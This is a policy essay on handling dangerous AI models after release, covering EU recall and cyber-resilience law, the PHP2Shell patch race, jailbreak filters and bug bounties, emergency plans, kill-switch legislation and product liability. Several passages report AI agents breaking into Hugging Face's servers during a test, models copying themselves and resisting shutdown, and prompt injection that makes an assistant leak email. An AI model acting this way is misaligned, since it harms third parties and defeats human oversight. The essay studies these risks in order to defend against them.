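*Article 93* of the EU AI Act, published online by the official AI Act Service Desk, allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict a model's supply, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office can first open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk posed by the model, roughly one serious enough to affect the whole European market, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

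The Commission has been able to enforce this power since August 2026. Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. There seems to be no public case of the Commission using the power in its first four months. This is weak evidence of how useful the power will be, since private dialogue or the threat of a request might lead to changes without becoming public.

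The developer of a hosted model can carry out such a request by closing the service in Europe. The developer of a published model can also withdraw it fairly easily, by deleting its own download page and asking platforms to remove other copies. It is much less clear how the developer would recall a published model. The AI Act defines recall only for AI systems, meaning products built around a model, as a measure aimed at returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. Returning a model file achieves nothing if the holder keeps a copy, and the developer cannot disable a file on someone else's computer.

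The definition depends on what a measure aims to achieve. A developer might therefore satisfy the Commission by contacting every customer it knows, publishing a warning, offering a safer version and asking cloud companies to stop running the old one, even if thousands of private copies kept working. Car recalls can also leave defective cars in use, but NHTSA can at least see how many remain.

Suppose 10,000 people each hold one copy of a dangerous model, and 100 of them want to misuse it. The developer offers a safer version, and 70% of holders switch, a higher rate than the average car recall achieves. That leaves 3,000 old copies, including all 100 held by people who want to misuse the model, since they have no reason to switch.

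| | Before the recall | 70% replaced | 95% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old copies | 10,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Held by people who want to misuse them | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Their share of old copies | 1% | 3.3% | 20% |

Raising the completion rate of a model recall from 70% to 95% would not stop anyone who wanted to misuse the model, although the same increase would be a remarkable achievement for a carmaker. A criminal who wants a model without effective safeguards will keep it because of the defect. Most owners of Takata air bags, by contrast, want a safe one, and those who skip the repair are usually hard to reach, busy or unconvinced.

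The number of old copies could also grow again. If one in ten holders gave a copy to somebody new each month, and the new holders did the same, the 3,000 would pass 10,000 after about 13 months:

3,000 × 1.1¹³ ≈ 10,400

An unrepaired car may stay on the road for years, but it doesn't produce more unrepaired cars.

Recall would work much better for faults that harm the person using the model. If a published model often miscalculated medicine doses, hospitals would want the corrected version, and replacing 70% of copies might prevent around 70% of the errors. The main difficulty would be telling the hospitals. A developer could ask for an email address before each download and send safety notices to it, as device manufacturers do. The notices would miss anyone who got the file from a friend or another website, just as a carmaker's recall letter may miss someone who bought the car used.

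## Software vulnerability duties and the repair of AI safeguards

Software companies often discover faults after a sale, and they normally send out a repair instead of recalling the product. For a long time they could mostly decide how quickly to do this and when to stop. The European Union has now made such repairs a legal duty that lasts for years after the sale.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most software and connected devices sold in Europe, except for a few classes with their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. For example, a company might sell a device for storing family photos, with a settings page written in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

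The company must keep an inventory of the main software components in the box. If somebody finds a flaw in PHP, the company can then look up which of its products are affected. It must publish a contact address for reporting flaws and a policy on how it handles reports. It must repair flaws without delay and supply security updates free of charge. Where possible, it must supply them separately from updates that add features, so that customers can get security fixes without accepting other changes.

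These duties last for a support period, which the company sets according to how long people are likely to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends.

The company also has to report any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, it must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. For a severe incident, such as a break-in at the server that sends out updates, the final report is due within a month.

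These reports go to a national computer security team and normally, at the same time, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They are not public, because disclosing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. In 2023, before the law passed, dozens of security experts objected that a government collection of unrepaired flaws would attract spies. The team that first receives a report may delay passing it on in exceptional cases, which the Commission defined more closely in December 2025.

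Only the reporting duties apply to manufacturers so far. They began on 11 September 2026. The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that they also cover products that were already on the market. The duties on inventories, disclosure policies, free updates and support periods start on 11 December 2027. That date seems firm, since the Irish government's cybersecurity centre still gave December 2027 when it updated *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (NCSC Ireland, 2026) on the day the reporting duties began.

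### Coordinated disclosure

Someone who publishes a flaw before a repair exists helps attackers, but keeping it secret indefinitely lets the company neglect it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder privately tells the maintainer, the person or organisation that looks after the software.
2. The maintainer tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. Both agree to keep it secret until a certain date, often about 90 days away.
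4. The maintainer writes and tests a repair, and may give it early to companies that run the software for many users.
5. The maintainer publishes the repair with a warning and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw publicly.
6. Users install the repair.

AI has made checking vulnerability reports much more work, because it helps people write both good reports and bad ones. At PHP, a small group of volunteers and paid developers handles them. Daubois writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) that one of them reads each report and tries to reproduce the flaw before it gets a verdict. Between July and October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

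PHP is free, so the Cyber Resilience Act does not treat the people who write it like the company selling the storage box. Volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act. An organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use can count as an "open-source software steward". The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to have a documented security policy, see that developers handle flaws effectively and encourage them to report flaws voluntarily. Stewards must also report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in the software's development, but the authorities cannot fine them.

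The PHP Foundation, which pays several of PHP's developers, appears to be a steward. The lighter rules are sensible, since heavy fines might drive a charity to stop maintaining software it gives away. But the rules do not make the businesses that depend on PHP help pay for its security. The storage company remains responsible for the PHP in its own product.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

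During a security audit of PHP in 2024, a developer noticed that a request could use up PHP's memory allowance while PHP was still preparing data. PHP might later treat the incomplete data as valid. Nobody could show that an attacker could exploit this, and each possible repair had drawbacks, such as requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

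On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, which had used AI in its research, reported a way to use this flaw to take over a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The flaw and a related one became known as PHP2Shell. PHP versions going back more than a decade were vulnerable.

The maintainers spent ten weeks preparing the repair and coordinating with the largest web hosting companies, so that those companies could protect their customers before the flaw became public. The flaw became known shortly before the planned date.

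| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The CVE numbers begin circulating online |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP publishes the repair, a day early |
| 23 October | A related flaw becomes public |
| 19 November | PHP repairs seven critical flaws, including a gap in the October repair |
| 23 November | News of another flaw that reopens the same route of attack |

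OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm's decoys received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the repair, and requests from only nine addresses in 48 hours. Amazon's earlier sighting is more worrying. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) infers that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaw themselves. Two research groups had reported it on the same day in August, so a third discovery is quite plausible.

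Some European governments took servers offline, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the repair came out, but the expected wave of successful break-ins did not follow. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of break-ins does not answer that question, because it could be explained by exaggerated danger or by hosting companies updating in time. Whittaker attributes the low number to both the early repairs and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws.

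The repair was also imperfect. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes an incomplete fix that had left some updated servers exposed. PHP closed this gap in November, and the flaw described in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) followed four days later.

### The race after a repair

A published repair tells attackers where to look, because they can compare the old code with the new. GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox's security fixes in the controlled experiments by Ament and colleagues. Suppose that half of the servers still unrepaired install an update every ten days. The share still exposed after t days is

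2^(−t/10)

If an attacker needs two weeks to work out the flaw, 38% of the servers are still vulnerable by then, compared with 93% if the attacker can do it in a day with the help of AI. Giving the repair to large hosting companies first therefore becomes more valuable as attackers get faster, although each additional company that knows about the flaw could leak it.

PHP no longer supports version 8.1 or anything older, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that these versions get no official fix. People running them can upgrade, which may break an old website, or use fixes that others have adapted for some of the older versions. Owners of the storage box may not know that it contains PHP, so they depend on its manufacturer to notice the problem. This is why the law requires an inventory as well as updates.

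### Why jailbreaks are harder to repair

Despite their difficulties, PHP's maintainers could find the faulty code, change it and test whether the attack still worked. A correct repair stops the same attack every time. A jailbreak is usually one example of a much broader weakness. The model has learned to refuse from a limited number of examples, so an unusual wording can fall outside what it learned, and there is no line of code that someone could correct to fix this.

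The developer can train the model further, change its instructions or put a better filter around it. Each of these lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, usually without reducing it to zero. Anthropic's new filter for Fable blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported more than 99% of the time. If 1% of attempts got through independently, someone who made 200 attempts would have a good chance of succeeding at least once:

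1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

On a hosted model, the developer would probably notice so many attempts.

A good repair should also cover variants of the reported jailbreak. Peng and colleagues tested a way to do this in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one example of each jailbreak strategy, had a model generate many similar ones, and trained a filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It protected less well against related attacks that differed more from the examples, cutting their success rate by a factor of about 15.

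A developer has to measure how many harmless requests a repair blocks, as well as how many attacks still succeed, because the easiest way to stop jailbreaks about biology would be to refuse every question about biology. Anthropic reported both figures in early 2025 for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the filters reduced the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, and increased the computation needed by about 24%.

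An earlier version had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, but Anthropic considered it impractical because it refused too many harmless requests. In January 2026 the company described a design that needed less computing power and wrongly blocked about 0.05% of real traffic. That rate is very low, but on a service with 100 million requests a day it would still mean 50,000 mistakes. The average can also hide differences between users, since a biologist may run into the filter every day while most other users never see it.

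PHP's maintainers faced a similar choice, since some possible repairs would have broken harmless add-ons. But they could eventually look for a repair that removed the flaw and kept the add-ons working. An AI filter may have to either block some honest requests or allow some harmful ones, because the two can use the same words.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Many software companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws privately. AI developers have begun to do the same for jailbreaks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of its filters. Over about a week, 339 people took part, and four got past all eight levels. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every level. Anthropic paid out $55,000. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that could get its newest models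 to answer a full set of dangerous biology questions.

These rewards are useful, but they show only what participants managed with the time and money available. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 measures progress more directly. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Repeated repairs and extra layers of protection can therefore make an attack much harder without making it impossible.

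Flaw reporting is less developed for AI than for ordinary software. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone concerned. Researchers need the legal protection because testing a jailbreak may violate the company's terms of use.

The shared system would deal with a problem that PHP, which has one maintainer, did not have. A jailbreak found in one company's model often works on several others. If the finder tells only one company, and that company later publishes the details, its competitors' users may be exposed without warning. Competitors would need to share reports before publication, which is awkward when a report also reveals how a company's safeguards work.

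Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so the last step of disclosure disappears. Neither attackers nor independent researchers can compare the old code with the new, so researchers have to test the model again to find out whether the repair works.

The developer of a model with published weights could copy PHP's practice of warning the largest hosts first. Cloud companies that run the model for customers could then add a filter before the jailbreak became public. People with private copies could still ignore the repair, and those who have fine-tuned away the model's refusals don't need a jailbreak.

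### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a model

The Act was written for software in general, and its application to AI models depends heavily on how people receive them.

| What the user receives | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A hosted model on a website | Generally not |
| The developer's own app, which uses its hosted model | To the app, and probably to the model as part of it |
| Another company's app, which uses the hosted model | To the app, but probably not to the model |
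| Downloaded weights | Unclear |
| A device or program sold with a model inside | Yes |

For the EU Cyber Resilience Act to apply, a product must reach users in a form they can run on their side, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so software that runs remotely is usually outside the Act. But the Act does cover remote processing if the manufacturer designed it and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. A chatbot app cannot work without its model, so a hosted model seems to be covered when people use it through its developer's own app. The Act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so the same model could fall outside the Act when people use it through another company's app.

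The Act defines software as computer code, while a model's weights are numbers that other code uses in its calculations. A regulator could reasonably treat the weights and the code as one product, but someone could also argue from the wording that weights are not software.

The Act also covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The consultancy Thomas Murray notes that free software is generally outside it unless the publisher makes money from it, for instance through other services. Sharma's argument that Chinese companies give away weights to sell related services would, if correct, weaken those companies' case for being outside the Act. Z.ai also could not be sure of the special treatment for open-source software, which requires a licence giving everyone the right to use and pass on the software freely. GLM-5.3's licence places an extra condition on the largest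 cloud companies.

Even where the Act applies, many jailbreaks would not need reporting. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires evidence that a malicious actor has abused it "in a system without permission of the system's owner". Someone who jailbreaks a model on their own computer is the system's owner, so the jailbreak does not meet this condition. The definition fits much better when hidden instructions in a web page make a visitor's AI assistant forward private emails. The Act mainly protects users from attackers, so it does little about harm caused by users themselves.

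### Supporting a retired model

Nobody can exploit a hosted model's flaws after its developer switches it off, but a published model may stay in use for years, as old versions of PHP have.

A five-year support period would be a heavy burden for a company that publishes models often. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after publishing GLM-5.2's weights. At that pace, it would have to support about 30 versions at once. The Act allows a manufacturer to repair only the latest version of its software if users of older versions can switch to it for free and without spending more on equipment. GLM-5.3 might qualify as a replacement for GLM-5.2 because both use the same base model, but a successor that needed twice the memory would not.

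Even a free replacement model creates work for the organizations that use it. A hospital that has tested one model on its patient records would also have to test the new one, which may make different mistakes. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the filter as a separate model, as OpenAI and Meta have done with some of their filters. The hospital could then update the filter several times a year and keep the model it had already tested.

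According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer no longer has to repair a product once its support period ends, but must still report exploited flaws. If the same rule applied to model weights, a developer might have to tell the authorities about an attack on a model it had abandoned years before. The report would still be useful, because cloud companies could stop offering the model and the hospital would know to replace it.

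## Emergency plans when an accident can happen anywhere

Repairs can take weeks. PHP's maintainers needed ten for theirs, and a new filter for a model can take two. If people are in danger before the repair is ready, somebody has to limit the harm or move them to safety, and this goes much better when everyone already knows what to do. The law therefore requires the most dangerous chemical sites to have emergency plans.

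### Two plans for one chlorine store

Article 12 of the European Union's Seveso III Directive requires two emergency plans for each upper-tier site. The operator writes the internal plan, which covers action on the site, and consults the people who work there. The operator also sends a public authority the information needed to write the external plan, which covers action outside the site. The authority has two years to write that plan and must give the public an early chance to comment on it.

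The European Union lists the contents of both plans in an annex. The internal plan identifies who can start the emergency procedures, who coordinates the work on site and who deals with the authority. It also describes what staff should do in each foreseeable emergency and what the first warning to the authority should contain. The external plan sets out who takes charge outside the site, how they call out the emergency services, and how they tell the public what to do.

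Operators and authorities must review and test their plans at least every three years. Neighbours, including schools and hospitals, receive safety instructions at least every five years without having to ask. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre considers it standard good practice to plan a response to every major accident scenario.

Suppose that a valve breaks at a store holding 30 tonnes of chlorine, and the gas escapes at a steady 5 kilograms a second. In a wind of 3 metres a second, the front of the cloud reaches a school 900 metres away in five minutes. That is too late to start planning an evacuation, so the teachers need to know already that they should bring the children indoors, shut the windows and turn off the ventilation. The tank is empty in under two hours:

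30,000 kg ÷ 5 kg per second = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

Planners can prepare for a leak from a chemical tank because they know where the tank is, how far a dangerous cloud could drift, which fire brigade will come, and that the release will end. Someone planning for the misuse of an AI model may know none of these things.

### The same tasks for an AI model

An emergency plan for a model has to cover the same five tasks.

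| Task | Chlorine store | Hosted model | Published or stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Gas detectors | Records of requests, reports from outsiders | Mostly reports from researchers and victims |
| Alert | Fire brigade and neighbours | Customers, authorities, other developers | Anyone whose systems the model could help attack |
| Limit | Close a valve | Restrict the model or switch it off | Remove public copies |
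| Protect those exposed | Keep people indoors | Warn the targets of answers already given | Repair or disconnect the targets |
| Recover | Clean up and restart | Fix the model and restore service | Repair the damage and expect further attacks |

A gas detector sounds at a set concentration, but *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which losing control of an AI model should set off an emergency response. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) suggests a possible one. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case" for it. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. This would catch a problem before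 anyone was hurt, but it could flood the agency with reports, since every new jailbreak weakens the claim that the safeguards work.

It is also less obvious whom to alert. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls for timely warnings to "the right sets of actors". A chlorine company has the same neighbours from year to year. But if a model can help people break into a certain brand of router, the developer first needs to reach the manufacturer, with which it may never have had contact.

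The wind carries the chlorine in one direction, while attackers using a model can strike anywhere. This difference matters more than the difference in speed. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* contrasts industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI failures that could spread through connected networks in minutes. This exaggerates the difference in speed, since the chlorine reached the school in five minutes.

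### Deployment corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early attempt to list what a developer could do about a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. The researchers adapted emergency procedures from cybersecurity and sorted the measures into five groups.

| Type of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block suspicious accounts, or admit only approved ones |
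| Limit the amount of use | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Restrict abilities | Filter answers, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut power to its servers or destroy it |

A developer can combine these measures. In one imagined case, a company raises its cap on requests, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. People soon use them to destabilise a small country and steal computer chip designs. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. This slows the harmful agents without interrupting an ambulance dispatcher, but it works only if the company has listed the exempt customers beforehand.

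O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to decide in advance what would trigger each measure and who could order it. Customers' contracts should allow for sudden restrictions, and customers should have a backup. Some measures could start automatically when a failure spreads too fast for people to react. Microsoft describes a similar sequence for AI incidents. It aims to reduce active harm within an hour by blocking known bad inputs and restricting access, extends these measures over the next day, and takes longer to fix the cause.

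Shutting down a model becomes harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could have built anything on them. Withdrawing an established model could break other companies' products and send customers to a less cautious competitor.

A major limit of the toolkit, acknowledged at the start of the paper, is that it applies only when the developer, or another company supplying the model, still controls access. The paper describes the restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

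Another of their imagined cases shows how an uncontrolled model can also disrupt a hosted one. Someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use it to write attacks that get past the filters on a rival company's hosted model. The company cannot repair the filters fast enough, so it withdraws its model even from approved customers, because attackers might take over their accounts. The company's customers lose their service while the leaked model keeps running.

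### Emergency powers for governments

China's emergency law divides the handling of a disaster into four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose measures for AI in each phase:

- To prepare, developers would set thresholds for dangerous abilities, share information about threats and keep a dedicated channel open to the authorities.
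- For early warning, they would test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while companies that rent out computing power looked for signs of a model copying itself.
- In an emergency, developers would restrict or suspend access, including for their own staff, and report to the authorities. Computing companies could cut off the hardware that a runaway model needed.
- During recovery, they would investigate what went wrong without blaming individuals, and rehearse past incidents and near misses.

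China already has some of the structure for responding to AI accidents. In February 2025, its national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for generative AI services, issued that September, define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. This leaves the response to accidents with published models somewhat underdeveloped, a gap that matters because Chinese companies publish so many of the best ones.

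US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face announced the attack on its servers. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. After certain incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps, in proportion to the danger. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

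The department would also consider requiring more gradual measures, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used.

The bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only publishes weights seems to fall outside this definition, but the department could later revise it after considering how companies make weights available. Rep. Ted Lieu argued for passing the bill this year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

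The bill may well not have covered the OpenAI agents' attack. It excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws in a controlled environment) and "other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the controlled environment, but the wording would give OpenAI a reasonable case that it still applied. The bill's drafters may not have known about the attack, since the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public.

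Hugging Face's chief executive has called for companies to publicly report attacks by AI agents but did not back the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. A separate draft Senate bill would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes much more drastic measures for catastrophes in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. If the cause is an accident, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers could separate the agents. If the system is resisting, governments might have to shut down data centres, then networks and, at worst, power supplies. They would have to eliminate the threat before switching anything back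 on, because hidden copies of the system could otherwise start again.

These measures could work without the developer's help, but a long power cut could kill people too. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends strengthening food, medicine and power supplies first, partly so that leaders would be less afraid to order a shutdown. Such measures would be disproportionate for a model that helps criminals break into hospitals.

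### Rehearsals

Seveso III requires tests because a plan can look complete and still fail. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) likewise argues that a completed computer security assessment does not show that defences and response procedures will work together.

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommended regular drills for companies that train or test AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, from limiting agents' access to informing the public. They include a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which might have helped Hugging Face if it had known whose agents were attacking it. The guidance covers agents that take significant actions without instructions. Ordinary misuse needs a separate plan because the model is following instructions, as when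 a criminal tells it to attack a hospital.

Politicians have also begun to practise for emergencies. In July, members of the House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). RAND runs exercises that imitate a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers during an AI crisis.

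AI companies are rehearsing for "the day after" a major attack that might cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and they expect one within six to twelve months, according to an Axios report. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises the report, arguing that cybersecurity officials and companies have repeated this story for thirty years, treating disaster as inevitable and the invented scenario as evidence of the threat. He is right that rehearsing for an attack doesn't show how likely one is. But a rehearsal can still reveal practical problems, just as a school fire drill can reveal a locked exit. A developer could use one to check whether its night staff can reach someone with the authority to switch off a model.

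### One dangerous model, supplied in three ways

In a hypothetical case, a researcher shows that a model can guide a novice through taking over a remote-access device that a thousand hospitals use. The manufacturer did not know about the flaw and needs three days to repair it.

If the model is hosted, the developer can reproduce the problem and block questions about the device, perhaps within an hour. If the filter fails, the developer can restore an older model. It can also search its records and might find that six accounts have already received the method. The hospitals still need a warning about those six users, but the police can start by investigating their accounts.

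If the model is published, the developer can confirm the danger and tell the manufacturer. Platforms and cloud companies can stop supplying the model, but anyone with a private copy can still get the answer. Announcing the danger is also risky, because criminals may learn which model to download and what to ask it.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests sharing information according to what each group needs. The public would learn that an investigation was under way, while only those working on the problem would receive details that could help someone repeat the attack. This makes sense, but the proposed timetable is too slow for the hospitals, because officials would mostly decide what to do on the second day and inform the public on the third. Hospitals may need to disconnect the device on Monday afternoon, and they can do so without knowing how the attack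 works.

If the model is stolen, fewer people probably have it, but they may be skilled and well funded. The developer cannot switch off the stolen copy, but it can use its own copy to search for other flaws the thief might find and report them to the manufacturers. The theft also gives the developer little reason to close its own service, since this would not affect the stolen copy and could take a useful tool away from defenders.

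The table shows who could act on that first day, and whether their action would help in each case.

| Who | Action and power | Hosted | Published | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Restrict or switch off the model, under its terms of service | Yes | No | No |
| Platforms and cloud companies | Remove the model or stop running it, under their own terms | Yes, where they supply it | For copies they host | Only if they recognise it |
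| Police | Obtain records and seize computers, usually with a court order | Yes | Once they have a suspect | Once they find the thief |
| Device manufacturer | Tell customers how to switch off the vulnerable feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity agency | Warn hospitals, and order some public bodies to act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospitals | Disconnect the device | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agency's power depends on who owns the device. In the United States, CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect vulnerable equipment, but it can usually only advise a private hospital.

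The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help on Monday, even if the model were hosted, because the government could issue an order only after a covered incident. Unintended conduct would count if it killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage, and on Monday nobody has yet attacked a hospital. Any action before then would be up to the developer.

### Protecting the targets

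In all three cases, the manufacturer, the agency and the hospitals can still act without control of the model, because they work on the target. The hospitals also want the repair, whereas criminals would not want to comply with a model recall.

A partial repair may still achieve surprisingly little. If attackers can easily find unrepaired devices and every attack on one succeeds, then

hospitals harmed = the smaller of (attacks that criminals can carry out, hospitals still unrepaired)

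Suppose a thousand hospitals need the same repair, and criminals have the time and people to attack 50 of them. After 900 hospitals have installed the repair, 100 are still vulnerable, so the criminals can still attack 50. The number of victims falls only when fewer than 50 hospitals remain unrepaired. AI makes this worse if it lets the same criminals carry out more attacks.

The agency therefore has to find the hospitals that have not responded. Internet scans, like those that security companies used to track PHP2Shell, can list the exposed devices. This list serves much the same purpose as a map of the danger zone around a chlorine tank. Someone then has to telephone the owners. In 2021 the FBI went further and got a court's permission to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned email servers, but the owners still had to repair the flaw that had let the hackers in.

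For a biological threat, the best point to intervene may be an order for synthetic DNA. A person who has learned from a model how to make a virus may still need to buy genetic material. The supplier can compare the order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is, without needing to know that the customer used a model. If a newly published model turns out to give instructions for a particular virus, the authorities could ask suppliers to watch for the relevant sequences straight away. However, a determined buyer will look for a supplier that doesn't check, or will split the order among several suppliers, so screening works best when every supplier does it and they can compare suspicious orders.

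Public warnings can also work when no one knows which model an attacker used. Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the US government's draft plan for major cyberattacks grades them on six levels by their consequences. The scale runs from white, for an insignificant or unconfirmed incident, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or people's lives.

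Experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) believe that familiar security measures and policies can largely control the threat from AI. This is encouraging for organisations that already use those measures, but less reassuring for a hospital that takes months to install a security patch. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem. If so, hospitals will need a regular budget and permanent staff to handle them.

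### Who pays for the protection

Protecting the targets moves much of the cost from the developer to everyone else. If 100,000 organisations each spend 20 hours on an urgent repair, at $50 an hour, the repairs cost $100 million in total, and the developer may pay none of it. A chlorine company, by contrast, has to pay for its own valves, scrubbers and internal plan, and in Britain the local authority can also charge it for preparing and testing the external plan.

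Supporters of open models reply that publishing a model helps defenders too, as it did when Hugging Face investigated the attack on its servers. The hospitals' security contractors could use the published model to look for other weaknesses without needing anyone's permission. Some of the cost would have arisen even without the model, since the device already had the flaw and somebody else might have found it.

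But the hospitals that most need help are often the least able to use a model. A large hospital may have a security team that can run it, while a small clinic may have one part-time technician who is already behind on repairs. Finding flaws faster doesn't help the clinic much if it can't install the fixes faster.

The reply is much stronger if defenders get the model first, as Z.ai's security partners did with GLM-5.3. The device manufacturer in the example needs only three days. If it or another early tester had found the flaw during a two-week head start, the repair could have reached the hospitals before the criminals got the model.

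## Who is responsible for copies the developer no longer controls

Victims of a chlorine leak can easily work out whom to ask for compensation, because one company ran the tank. Responsibility is harder to assign for a published model, which may pass through several hands before it does any harm. For example, a developer trains it, a stranger alters it, a website hosts the altered copy, and a criminal uses it. The law already deals with long supply chains for ordinary products, and usually starts with the manufacturer.

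### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. As with the Cyber Resilience Act, it is unclear whether a bare file of weights counts as software.

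Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they did not use for work. If a criminal locks a hospital's computers, the hospital cannot recover its losses this way, but a patient injured as a result might have a claim. A licence that disclaims all liability does not affect the patient's rights, because manufacturers cannot limit them by contract.

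The directive takes effect through national laws, and at least one country is late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put its bill before parliament by 4 December. The directive also excludes models already in circulation when it starts to apply. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, so the new rules do not cover that release, however long people use it.

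### Control after the sale

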